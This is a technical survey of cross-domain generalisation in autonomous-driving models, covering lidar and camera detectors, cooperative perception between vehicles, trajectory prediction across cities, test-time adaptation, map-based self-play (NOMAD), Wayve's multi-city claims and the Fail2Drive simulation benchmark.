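PIXOR's results were an early sign that size was only part of the explanation. Trained on Waymo and tested on KITTI, it scored 9.8% in the bird's-eye view, compared with 51.9% for PointRCNN. PointRCNN resamples each scan to a fixed number of points, and when Wang and colleagues did the same for PIXOR, its score rose to 28.6%. When PIXOR was trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo, resampling lowered its score from 28.3% to 13.4%.

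Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, isolated the effect of the sensor by deleting beams from KITTI's scans while keeping the streets, cars and labels the same. They trained nine detectors on the full 64 beams. When tested with 32 beams, the detectors scored between 70% and 78% on cars, and with 16 beams they scored between 44% and 56%. PointRCNN's score on pedestrians fell from 52% with 32 beams to 21% with 16. Reducing the number of beams is therefore enough to lower scores sharply, even within the same country.

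In the same study, Eskandar and colleagues tested the size explanation directly by resizing the detectors' anchors after training. An anchor is a template box that many detectors start from and the network then adjusts. For one detector trained on Waymo, resizing the anchors raised the score on KITTI from 16.4% to 66.8%, but on nuScenes only from 18.7% to 21.3%. Average car sizes in Waymo and nuScenes are similar, so there was little to correct. A more likely cause of the low nuScenes score is the difference in lidar points per car, which Soum-Fontez and colleagues found to average 530 in Waymo and 108 in nuScenes.

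Eskandar and colleagues chose the anchors using the target's labels, so the gains show what a developer could achieve with those labels. The best anchor was always smaller than the one used in training, even when the target's cars were larger, so the gains cannot come only from matching the cars' real size.

Beam count is also a poor guide to how many points a lidar records on each car. ONCE's lidar has 40 beams and KITTI's has 64, but cars in ONCE contain more points on average (424 compared with 253) because traffic in dense Chinese cities is closer to the sensor. In Soum-Fontez and colleagues' tests, a detector trained on ONCE scored 43.0% on KITTI, close to the 47.4% scored by one trained on KITTI. A detector trained on KITTI scored only 9.9% on ONCE, compared with 60.2% for one trained on ONCE. They point to KITTI's short cars and its labels, which cover only the view ahead, as reasons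 for the poor transfer to ONCE.

### Cameras at a different height

A detector that works from a single image has to infer distance, so it depends heavily on the camera's position. The point where a car 30 metres away touches the ground appears 2.9 degrees below the horizon from a camera 1.5 metres above the road, and 4.3 degrees below it from a camera at 2.26 metres. A model trained only on images from the lower camera would associate the 4.3-degree angle with a car 20 metres away.

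*CHARM3R* (2025) reports that changing the camera height by 0.76 metres lowered a leading single-camera detector's 3D AP by 35 points. A drop that large matters to a carmaker moving a detector from a saloon to a van. The paper proposes averaging two distance estimates whose errors go in opposite directions as the camera height changes. This improved results in the CARLA simulator, but *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), the thesis that includes this work, acknowledges that it does not fully solve the problem.

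*CoIn3D* (2026) tests the effect of changing the whole camera layout by redrawing nuScenes scenes as Waymo's cameras would have seen them, so the streets and cars stay the same. Direct transfer gave a mean AP (the average over classes) of 12.6%, compared with 43.6% for a reference model. Correcting for the camera layout raised it to 40.1%. On real Waymo sequences with steep roads, a detector trained on nuScenes scored 51.6% even with the correction, compared with 63.8% for one trained on Waymo.

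### The gap in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has narrowed the gap for some pairs of datasets, but it remains wide for others. In *AutoExpert* (2025), a standard lidar detector trained on Argoverse 2 still degraded severely on nuScenes, which uses a different lidar. *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (2026) found that transfer between Waymo and nuScenes worked substantially better than transfer involving KITTI. That study tested segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every point and does not have to estimate the hidden length of a car. KITTI must therefore differ from the others in ways that a size correction cannot fix.

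Training on several datasets at once has had mixed results. Soum-Fontez and colleagues report better results on datasets left out of training, but *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025) notes that mixed training does worse on each dataset than training on that dataset alone. *CoIn3D* found that mixing camera datasets helped only when the model also corrected for the layout of the cameras. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes doubling the number of passes through the data because mixed data are harder to learn from.

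Mixing datasets works better for lidar scene flow, the task of estimating how each point moves between scans. *UniFlow* (2025) reports large gains both on datasets used in training and on new ones, and suggests that detection benefits less because datasets define their classes differently. That is plausible, given that datasets classify pickups and cyclists differently. But scene flow concerns only visible points, so the result fits the explanation based on hidden car sizes equally well.

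Part of the remaining gap may matter little for safety. If a detector draws a 3.9-metre box for a 4.8-metre car straight ahead, the overlap is 0.81 whether the box lines up with the car's rear or its front. But a box lined up with the front makes the car appear 0.9 metres further away than it is, so a following driver or program would brake too late. Zhang and colleagues propose a score of 1 / (1 + G), where G adds up the errors in metres at the corners and edges nearest the sensor. The box lined up with the rear gets 1 and the other gets about 0.36. Ordinary AP, including the scores in Wang's study, cannot separate the two errors, so a fall from 85% to 12% does not show how many cars the detector placed dangerously far away.

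### Sharing points, features or boxes

Connected vehicles can also combine their observations, an approach called cooperative perception. A car that cannot see past a lorry may learn about a cyclist from the car on the other side. There are several ways to do this, and they differ in how much data the cars send:

- In early fusion, cars send raw lidar points, and the receiver runs its detector on all of them together.
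- In intermediate fusion, each car's network turns its scan into features, a grid of numbers that describes the scene from above, and the receiver combines the grids before it predicts boxes.
- In late fusion, each car sends only its finished boxes, and the receiver removes duplicates.

Xu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *V2V4Real*, compared all three with a Tesla and a Ford that drove within 150 metres of each other around Columbus, Ohio. They also simulated a delay of 100 milliseconds by giving the receiver the other car's previous scan. The table shows AP over the whole test area at an overlap of 0.7, with CoBEVT, one of the best networks in the comparison, as the example of intermediate fusion:

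| | Data per scan | No added delay | 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One car alone | 0 | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Late fusion | 0.003 MB | 26.7% | 22.4% |
| Early fusion | 0.96 MB | 32.1% | 25.8% |
| Intermediate fusion (CoBEVT) | 0.20 MB | 36.0% | 29.7% |

At ten scans a second, a vehicle needs about 77 megabits a second to share raw points, 16 to share compressed features and 0.24 to share finished bounding boxes. Sharing compressed features, known as intermediate fusion, also gives the highest accuracy in this comparison, although raw points contain more information.

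The delay removes almost all of the benefit of late fusion at this threshold. A box shared by another car is out of position by the distance the object has since moved, and for a 4.8-metre car an offset of 85 centimetres is enough to miss the threshold. A car travelling faster than about 30 km/h moves further than that in 100 milliseconds, so its box fails unless it is corrected for motion. At a looser threshold of 0.5, late fusion still scores 50.2% after the delay, compared with 39.8% for one car alone, so the shared boxes remain useful as a warning that something is there.

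Cooperation helps most far from the receiving car. Between 50 and 100 metres, again at the 0.5 threshold, one car alone scores 4.8%, while CoBEVT scores 49.1%, or 30.5% with the delay. When to cooperate can also depend on the network. In *Meta Learning Based Adaptive Cooperative Perception in Nonstationary Vehicular Networks*, Qu, Qin and Zhuang (2024) train a controller to decide when to cooperate as conditions change, but they evaluate it by computing energy, not detection accuracy.

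### Why features from different models do not match

Xu and colleagues used two cars with the same model of lidar and jointly trained the networks that combined the cars' features. Cars from competing makers will rarely have either advantage. Unlike finished bounding boxes, which any receiver can interpret, features have meaning only within the network that produced them.

Suppose one network uses the first number in each grid cell for the edge of a car and the second for open road, and another network does the reverse. Each works well alone because its later layers learned to read that network's order. If one network adds the other's grid to its own, it mixes car edges with open road. Ordinary training doesn't push two networks towards the same order, and Maleki and Radha (2026) point out in *PEARL* that even matching architectures produce different features if their training differs.

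*HyDRA* (Song, Kang and Ahn, 2026) tested this on V2X-Real, a dataset from real vehicles and roadside units. Two of the receiver's three partners had the same architecture and training data as the receiver but had been trained separately. Fusing features from the receiver and all three partners gave an AP of 23.8% at an overlap of 0.7, slightly below the 24.5% from combining finished detection boxes. The separately trained partners had also been trained to work alone, while the receiver had been trained to cooperate, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Either way, a car that checked only its partner's declared architecture would have fused features that did not match.

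### Letting unlike partners join

*An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HEAL, a method that gives all cars a common feature format. Developers first use data from a group of identical cars to train a network that fuses features and predicts bounding boxes, then freeze it. The maker of a new type of car connects its own encoder, the part that turns sensor data into features, to the frozen network and trains only the encoder. Training can reduce errors only by making the encoder produce features that the frozen network can use. The maker can train the encoder on its own data without revealing its model.

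In a simulated test, Lu and colleagues started with one car with a 64-beam lidar and added unlike partners one at a time. F-Cooper in the table is an older method of fusing features, which they retrained completely at each step. The scores are AP at an overlap of 0.7:

| Partners so far | Alone | Late fusion | F-Cooper | HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camera car | 60.6% | 59.9% | 62.8% | 72.6% |
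| Plus a 32-beam lidar car | 60.6% | 68.5% | 51.7% | 81.2% |
| Plus a second camera car | 60.6% | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.3% |

With F-Cooper, adding data from two more cars gave a worse result than using one car's sensors alone. HEAL's result improved a lot with the second lidar but barely changed with the second camera car. When Lu and colleagues removed HEAL's three main components, its score fell to 57.8%, which is also below the single car's score. Restoring only the alignment of new encoders raised it to 73.2%, so most of the gain comes from aligning the features.

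These scores come from simulation, which is a serious limitation. In *V2V4Real*, Xu and colleagues trained five cooperative networks on simulated data of the same family and tested them on their own real recordings. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, the best score was 32.6%, compared with 66.5% after training on real data. A single-car network trained on real data scored 39.8%. Adapting the cooperative networks to the unlabelled real scans raised their best score to 40.2%, about level with the single-car network.

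HEAL also worked when Lu and colleagues trained and tested it on real data from a car and a roadside unit in China. At an overlap of 0.5, it scored between 65.8% and 77.0%, depending on the pair of sensors, compared with 39.2% for the car alone. Late fusion scored between 34.1% and 37.6%, so adding a partner's finished boxes can also make detection worse.

HEAL's successors mostly try to make it easier for newcomers to join. *Faster-HEAL* (2026) criticises HEAL for retraining every newcomer's encoder. *HeteroPROMPT* (2026) leaves the encoder unchanged and trains only a small set of added values that adjust the encoder's features. *GT-Space* (2026) builds the common format from the correct boxes in the training data and gives each newcomer a light adapter.

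All of these methods need some training before two cars meet. Song and colleagues avoid this with a check on the road. The receiver runs the partner's features through its own network and compares the resulting boxes with the ones the partner reports. If they agree, it fuses the features. Otherwise it uses only the partner's finished boxes, which is known as late fusion. With ten shared objects in view, the check classifies a partner correctly at least 97% of the time after one scan. With only one shared object, it wrongly rejects 42% of compatible partners after one scan and 3% after ten. When it wrongly rejects a partner, the receiver can still use late fusion.

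On V2X-Real, with partners of different architectures, this method scored 33.5% at an overlap of 0.7, compared with 32.6% for HEAL, 23.2% for late fusion and 18.4% for the car alone. The top two methods improve on the single car by far more than they differ from each other, so how easily a partner can join may matter more than the small difference in accuracy. Maleki and Radha's method selects one of several ready-made adapters in 1.67 milliseconds, without needing to know the partner's equipment. It beats random selection by an average of 8.2% in AP at the same threshold, but random selection is a weak baseline.

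### When a partner is wrong about its position

To combine any of these data, the receiver has to know where its partner is and which way it faces. Song and colleagues added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres in each horizontal direction and 0.4 degrees in heading. An error of 0.4 degrees moves an object 50 metres away by another 35 centimetres. Their method includes a step that corrects the positions of some partners, but the errors still had a large effect:

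| | Alone | Cooperating, exact positions | Cooperating, position errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, overlap 0.3 | 64.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Vehicles, overlap 0.7 | 32.1% | 59.1% | 29.2% |
| Trucks, overlap 0.7 | 23.1% | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| Pedestrians, overlap 0.3 | 32.9% | 44.2% | 16.6% |

AP across all classes at the 0.7 threshold falls from 33.5% to 21.6%, which is still above the 18.4% the car scores alone. The cooperating car finds many more vehicles than it would alone, but it places them less precisely, and its score on pedestrians is half what it would be without help. A pedestrian's box is about 0.8 metres long, so a 43-centimetre error along its length makes a detection fail even at the loose threshold. With errors of this size, a car would probably do better to use its partners' data for objects it can't see and its own sensors for pedestrians it can see.

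## Prediction and driving tests across cities

After a car detects the road users around it, its software has to predict where they will go and choose the car's path. Both tasks depend on local conditions that matter less for detection, such as junction layout, the side of the road people drive on and how readily drivers give way. In most published tests, as in the lidar tests, researchers train a model in one place and measure its error in another.

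### Three prediction datasets in one format

*UniTraj* (Feng, Bahari and colleagues, 2024) reports a broad test of this kind for trajectory prediction, using nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo's motion dataset. The three datasets differ in format as well as content. Argoverse 2 provides five seconds of past movement, nuScenes two and Waymo one. Only Waymo's includes vehicle sizes, and the spacing of points on the maps varies. To keep these differences out of the results, the researchers cut every recording to two seconds of history and six seconds of future, used only position, velocity, heading and values calculated from them, and redrew all the maps with points half a metre apart.

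Each model proposes six possible paths for a vehicle and gives each one a probability. The error measure, brier-minFDE, uses the path that ends closest to where the vehicle really was after six seconds:

brier-minFDE = d + (1 − p)²

Here d is the distance in metres between the two end points, and p is the probability the model gave to that path. If the best path ends 1.5 metres from the true end point and had a probability of 0.4, the score is 1.5 + (1 − 0.4)² = 1.86. A lower score is better. The measure is lenient, because five of the six paths can be badly wrong without affecting d.

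These are the scores of MTR, the largest of the three models in the study:

| Trained on | Training paths | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 32,000 | 2.86 | 4.50 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 | 180,000 | 3.72 | 2.08 | 4.68 |
| Waymo | 1,800,000 | 3.10 | 3.63 | 2.13 |
| All three | 2,012,000 | 2.27 | 1.99 | 2.13 |

On Waymo's data, MTR scores 2.13 when trained on Waymo and 7.38 when trained on nuScenes. The score is the error of the model's best guess in metres plus a probability term of at most 1, so the nuScenes-trained model's best guess was off by at least 6.38 metres on average, more than the length of a car.

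The loss is much smaller in the other direction. On nuScenes, the Waymo model scores 3.10, only 8% worse than the model trained on nuScenes. But the Waymo model had 56 times as much training data, so this table can't show whether its advantage comes from the amount of data or from what the data contain.

### Volume and variety

Feng and colleagues separated the two by repeating the test with 30,000 paths from each dataset. They used AutoBot, a much smaller model. The last two rows add the full Waymo dataset and a mixture for comparison:

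| Trained on | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, 30,000 | 3.38 | 4.48 | 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2, 30,000 | 4.67 | 2.90 | 5.07 |
| Waymo, 30,000 | 4.42 | 4.04 | 3.22 |
| Waymo, 1,800,000 | 3.73 | 3.23 | 2.47 |
| 30,000 from each | 3.25 | 2.80 | 3.13 |

With equal amounts of training data, Waymo is still the better source for both nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and Argoverse 2 is a better source than nuScenes for Waymo. Choosing the better source lowers the error by 5% to 26%. Using 60 times as much Waymo data also lowers the error, by 16% on nuScenes and 20% on Argoverse 2.

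Training on the mixture gives better results on both nuScenes and Argoverse 2 than training on the full Waymo dataset, with a twentieth of the data. The mixture contains examples from each test dataset, so this result is evidence that local data helps, but not that variety helps in general.

Feng and colleagues attribute Waymo's advantage to a wider range of manoeuvres. Its data contain about twice the share of turns. They also contain a smaller share of easy paths, where a simple extrapolation of the vehicle's movement ends within 10 metres of its actual endpoint. Such paths make up about 24% of the Waymo data, compared with 42% of nuScenes and 46% of Argoverse 2.

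The scores for individual manoeuvres fit this explanation. Training MTR on all three datasets instead of nuScenes alone cut its error on nuScenes from 8.13 to 2.98 for right U-turns and from 4.85 to 2.82 for left turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 for straight driving. The error rose slightly for stationary vehicles and barely changed for the hardest paths, so more data of the same kinds may not help with those paths.

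This argument is about varied manoeuvres rather than varied places. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, tested places more directly by training models on nuPlan recordings from Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore and testing them on Argoverse 2 scenes from Miami and Austin. Geographic diversity improved generalisation more than data volume did. However, these models only score how surprising a scene is, and do not predict other vehicles' paths or drive.

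### Three cities in one dataset

A common format can't remove every difference between datasets, because each maker labels its recordings in its own way. Feng and colleagues therefore also compared cities within nuPlan, training AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each:

| Trained in | Pittsburgh | Boston | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

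Every model performs best in the city it was trained on. The Pittsburgh model's score, where lower is better, rises from 2.4 in Pittsburgh to 3.5 in Singapore, and the Singapore model's rises from 2.1 in Singapore to 4.9 in Pittsburgh. Labelling is unlikely to explain these gaps, so they are better evidence than the comparison between datasets that the cities themselves differ.

The side of the road a city drives on can't fully explain how well a model works in other cities. Feng and colleagues expected the Singapore model to do worst on average because Singapore drives on the left. But Boston and Pittsburgh both drive on the right, and the Boston model still has a larger error in Pittsburgh (4.1) than in Singapore (3.4). The Pittsburgh model also does much better in Boston than the Boston model does in Pittsburgh. Perhaps Pittsburgh's recordings include manoeuvres that are rare in Boston's,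 but the study does not test this.

### A Boston planner in Singapore

An end-to-end driving model goes further than prediction and turns camera images into a planned path for the car itself. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, trained one such model, SparseDrive, only on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore. Position error is the distance between the planned position and the human driver's, averaged over one, two and three seconds ahead. The "adapted" columns show the results when the model adjusts itself during the drive:

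| Place | Position error | Adapted | Collision rate | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |

The position error roughly doubles. No model was trained on Singapore alone for comparison, so harder scenes could explain some of the increase. Their effect is probably small, because the standard SparseDrive, trained on both cities, averages about 0.6 metres of error across all of nuScenes.

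The collision rates are less reliable. A collision here means the planned path overlaps a recorded road user. nuScenes has only about 18,000 labelled frames from all of Singapore, so the improvement of 0.04 percentage points in Queenstown amounts to at most about seven frames.

### How the planner adapts during a drive

Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using the unlabelled data it meets. Fang and colleagues change only the scale and offset values in some of the network's normalisation layers, which keep the signals inside the network within a steady range. In SparseDrive this means 7,680 numbers out of about 86 million. At each new frame, the method takes these steps:

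1. Measure how uncertain the detector is. A detection with 60% confidence counts as more uncertain than one with 90%.
2. Compare the car's position now with the position the model predicted for this moment from the previous frame.
3. Change the 7,680 numbers slightly to reduce both the uncertainty and the prediction error.
4. Limit each number to within 0.005 of a moving average of its recent values.
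5. Recalculate the prediction from step 2 with the new numbers, and undo the change unless it improved.

Reducing uncertainty alone would be risky, because a detector can become more confident in a wrong answer. The comparison in step 2 provides a check from outside the network. Without the limits in the last two steps, small errors could accumulate, because each update builds on the one before.

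In Singapore, the method removed 10% to 36% of the increase in position error. In One-North, for example, the error rose by 0.45 metres and the method removed 0.16 metres of that. Each scene lasts about 20 seconds and the numbers are reset before the next one, so the test can't show whether the method would stay stable for a whole day.

A more serious limitation is that a human was driving. The car's position at each frame is where the human took it, so the model receives the right answer after a slight delay. If the model were driving, the position would result from its own plan. If that plan were bad but the car followed it accurately, the error in step 2 would be almost zero and would lead to little correction.

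Fang and colleagues ran a small test in which the models control a simulated car. It covered ten routes and five driving models, with noise added to the camera images instead of a change of city. Adaptation reduced the number of routes with a collision for three models, with the largest drop from seven to four, and left it unchanged for the other two. Two of the five models completed more routes successfully. The researchers reported the configuration with the best driving score when they had tried several, so these results are somewhat optimistic. The results suggest that the method can work without a human driver, but the test did not examine whether it helps in a new city.

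### Why recorded drives are limited evidence

The Singapore test is an open-loop test, like the prediction tests above, so it leaves out the compounding errors that can follow a model's first mistake. Other road users can't react to the planned path either. A plan to brake early for a pedestrian may be safe but still counts as an error if the human driver braked late.

A planner can also have a low position error without responding to the scene around it. *RoCA* (2025), which proposes another way to make planners more robust in new cities, lists scores for several models on nuScenes. One of them, AD-MLP, plans from the car's own recent motion and uses no camera images. Its average error is 0.66 metres, the same as that of PARA-Drive, which uses cameras. On a selected subset of harder scenes, the position errors are still close, at 1.13 metres for AD-MLP and 1.08 metres for PARA-Drive, but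 AD-MLP's collision rate is 1.40%, compared with 0.24% for PARA-Drive.

SparseDrive's error doubles in Singapore, which is good evidence that the model imitates local drivers less accurately there, but much weaker evidence about how often it would crash.

### Practice on a map of the new city

A closed-loop test, in which the model's actions change what it encounters next, avoids some of these problems. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, used one to test NOMAD, a method for adapting a driving policy (a model that chooses a car's movements) to a new city with no recordings of people driving there. The researchers work at universities, though Waymo funds the lead author. Their main example moves a policy from Boston to Singapore:

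1. Train a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston.
2. Take 3,200 segments of a lane-level map of Singapore and generate eight traffic scenarios on each. A program places cars on the lanes at random and gives each a starting speed and a goal further along the road.
3. Let copies of the policy drive all the moving cars, which is called self-play. A car gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
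4. Update the policy to score more points, minus a penalty for moving away from the Boston policy.
5. Repeat for a billion steps of simulated driving, which took 72 hours of computing on one graphics processor or the equivalent on several.

The penalty keeps the policy's driving similar to a human's, since the points alone would reward any movement that reaches the goal. It is 0.08 times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

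D = Σ π₀(a) ln(π₀(a) / π(a))

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the Boston policy takes action a, and π(a) is the probability that the new policy does. Suppose that at one junction the Boston policy takes a wide turn half the time and a tight turn otherwise. If the new policy takes the wide turn only 10% of the time, D is 0.51. If it takes it only 1% of the time, D is 1.61. D therefore penalises the new policy fairly lightly for changing how often it takes an action, but much more heavily for abandoning an action that Boston drivers often take.

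The researchers tested the policies on 800 recorded Singapore scenes that they had kept out of training. Realism, on a scale from 0 to 1, measures how closely the simulated driving matches human driving in speed, spacing and position on the road:

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19.5% | 0.61 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42.3% | 0.68 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.70 |
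| NOMAD | 87.3% to 94.3% | 0.76 to 0.77 |

NOMAD's results are a range because Wang and colleagues saved the policy at many points in training, and the versions that succeeded more often were slightly less realistic. Most of the gain came from staying on the road, as failed runs in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9% of all runs.

The Boston policy succeeds in only 56% of scenes in Boston, and a policy that imitates Singapore drivers does about as well in Singapore. Moving the Boston policy to Singapore therefore lowers its success rate by only about 13 percentage points, while NOMAD raises it by about 50, from 42% to over 90%. Much of that gain must come from practice, which improves a weak policy trained on only 3,200 scenes.

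The map of the new city still matters. A policy given the same kind of practice in Boston and then tested in Singapore did better than plain imitation but remained far below NOMAD. Adding 3,200 recorded human drives from Singapore to the training brought only a modest further gain.

The study also tested whether driving on different sides of the road explains the loss. Mirroring the Singapore map so that traffic drives on the right raised the Boston policy's success rate only from 42.3% to 44.0%. NOMAD also brought similar gains between Boston and Pittsburgh, where traffic already drives on the right. As in the prediction tests, road layout seems to matter more than the side people drive on.

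### What the simulator and the success measure leave out

A run succeeds if the car comes within 2 metres of its goal at some point in nine seconds. A car that collides or leaves the road loses points in training but keeps driving, so it can hit another vehicle, continue to its goal and count as a success. Under NOMAD's control, failed runs with a collision make up only 0.7% of all runs, but this figure leaves out any collisions in successful runs.

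The driving task is also much simpler than a real one:

- The policy receives exact positions of nearby vehicles and roads, so it never has to detect anything, and its inputs do not include pedestrians or cyclists.
- The simulator moves each car directly, by up to 2 metres forwards or sideways every tenth of a second, without modelling its tyres or steering.
- The median test scene starts with three vehicles.
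- All the Singapore scenes come from one district, One-North, and the training and test scenes share its road network.

In the main test, the policy also drives all the other cars, so these cars may cooperate in ways that human drivers would not. Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the other cars with recordings of human traffic. Success rates fell, but NOMAD still beat the unadapted policy by a wide margin.

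The method did use some information from the Singapore recordings. The researchers estimated traffic density from them and, because their map had no speed limits, substituted the highest starting speed in each recorded scene. This reliance on the recordings is minor, because a developer could get traffic density and speed limits from public sources, and moderate errors in the density made little difference. Incomplete maps are a bigger problem, and the researchers report failures around kerbside parking and car parks that the map did not show.

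NOMAD's results therefore support the fairly narrow conclusion that a policy can learn the road layout of a new district from a map. They provide little evidence about whether it could interpret camera images there. *CityGen* (2026), by researchers at a Chinese company and Xi'an Jiaotong University, addresses that problem by generating synthetic street images from a detailed map of the new city, without using any labels from that city. It reports better results in detection, image segmentation and planning. A developer would probably need both kinds of adaptation.

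### Large training sets or local adaptation

Some companies argue that a model trained on enough varied data doesn't need to be adapted separately to each city. The best known is Wayve, a British company that licenses driving software to carmakers. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes taking one model to 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without retraining it or using detailed maps. The cars drove for over 10,000 hours under human supervision, with about half of that time in dense urban areas.

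Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of the cities, or about 13, and a small amount from carmakers and other companies for another 47%. By late 2025 the tour had passed 500 cities. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, a Wayve investor, describes the driving as "zero-shot", meaning without fine-tuning for each city before deployment. Under that definition, a city can count as zero-shot even if the training data, which come from more than 70 countries, include its streets.

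Wayve's account of the 90 cities gives no rate of crashes or of interventions by the supervising drivers. There would have been 10,000 interventions if the drivers took over once an hour, but only 100 if they took over once every 100 hours. Both figures fit the published description, but the higher rate would be a much bigger problem for a car without a driver.

According to a company announcement carried by Automotive World, Wayve's model approached its British level of performance in the United States after training on 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks. Training on a mixture of British, American and German data improved performance in all three countries more than training on local data alone. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that in Germany, models trained on British and American data together had consistently lower loss. Loss measures how well a model's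 outputs fit recorded driving, so this result has the same weaknesses as other open-loop evidence.

Wayve's results from Japan suggest that local data are still valuable. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) reports that the cars completed drives on the first day, and that performance on an undisclosed internal measure roughly doubled after a month of collecting local data. EVMagz gives later gains of up to 275% in Japan and 150% in the United Kingdom. Some of the Japanese gain probably came from a better model overall, since the British gain is unlikely to reflect adaptation to a new country. If the two figures are comparable, performance rose to as much as 3.75 times its earlier level in Japan and 2.5 times in Britain, and local adaptation might explain the remaining factor of 1.5.

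Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, makes a similar claim about vehicles instead of cities. By the company's own account, its software drove a new model of Volvo truck without any new training data.

Ullrich and colleagues argue that full generalisation is neither likely nor appropriate, because traffic law and social expectations differ between countries. They propose training a general model first, then fine-tuning it with a separate reward model for each country, and finally adapting it to each type of vehicle. They do not test this proposal experimentally, but the underlying point is sound. Turning right at a red light is generally legal in the United States but illegal in Germany without a special sign. The same scene can therefore require different outputs, and more data cannot fix this unless the input identifies the country.

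Each country may not need its own model. A satellite position or the look of the road signs could indicate which country the car is in, and Wayve says its model learned American behaviours such as turning right on red. A large shared model would still need examples from both countries, or at least a description of their rules.

The academic and company results conflict less than they seem to. The academic tests show that models trained on one city or dataset lose a lot of accuracy elsewhere, and that local data or a local map recovers part of the loss. None of them used a training set as large or varied as Wayve's, so such a training set might still remove most of the problem. Wayve's tour shows that one model can drive in many cities with a person ready to take over, but not whether it drives equally well in all of them. Robotaxi companies, whose cars have no such person on board, still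 mostly expand one city at a time.

Wayve could provide much better evidence by publishing the number of interventions per 1,000 kilometres in London and in the 13 cities that were new to its model, along with the same figures after adding local data. It presumably already has this data.

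## Simulation experiments that change one condition at a time

If a model drives worse in Singapore than in Boston, the cause could be the junctions, the light, the local drivers or the side of the road people drive on. All of these differ between the two cities, so the lower score can't show which one is responsible. More recordings from Singapore would not separate these causes, because each recording contains the same combination of differences. Mirroring Singapore's map changed only the side of the road, and a simulator can change many other conditions separately.

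The usual design is a paired test, in which a model drives the same route with and without one change. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 of 100 routes in one town and 60 of 100 in another. The gap could arise because the second town has harder junctions. If both tests use the same 100 junctions and only the obstacles differ, the junctions cannot explain the gap.

### One hundred pairs of routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) presents a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 metres. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One has a standard CARLA situation of the kind the models were trained on, and the other has a scenario from one of 17 new classes, such as a deer crossing the road where a pedestrian would normally cross. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios. The researchers tested seven learned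 models, with three random seeds each.

The experiments use three scores. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without any collision or traffic violation. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the driving score a and the success rate b, 2ab / (a + b).

| Model | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Combined, familiar | Combined, changed | Relative drop in combined score |
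|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 30.3 | 27.5 | 9.1% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 41.2 | 33.9 | 17.6% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 52.5 | 48.5 | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 72.4 | 61.5 | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0% | 95.3% | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

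Across the seven learned models, the success rate falls by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. The combined score falls by only 16.3% because it includes the driving score, which gives partial credit and falls by about 8.6%. Suppose a model completes ten routes perfectly, but after the change it has a collision on two of them, which cuts its score on each from 100 to 60. Its success rate falls by 20%, its driving score by 8% and its combined score by about 14%.

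Relative drops can also make weak models look robust. TCP loses only 9.1%, but it also fails most of the familiar routes. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore focus on the four models with combined scores above 70 on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0.

### Failures with perfect information about objects

PlanT 2.0 has no cameras or lidar, and the simulator gives it the true positions of the objects around it. Its combined score still falls by 25.0%, the most of any model. On the changed routes it does worse than TransFuser++, which detects objects with a camera and lidar. Poor perception therefore can't be the only cause of the drop.

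The construction scenarios suggest that models also fail because they depend on particular objects. A standard CARLA construction site has traffic cones and a large warning sign. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT 2.0's combined score fell from 100 to 0, although the sign still blocked the lane. TransFuser++ depended on the sign instead, and its score fell from 33 to 0 without it.

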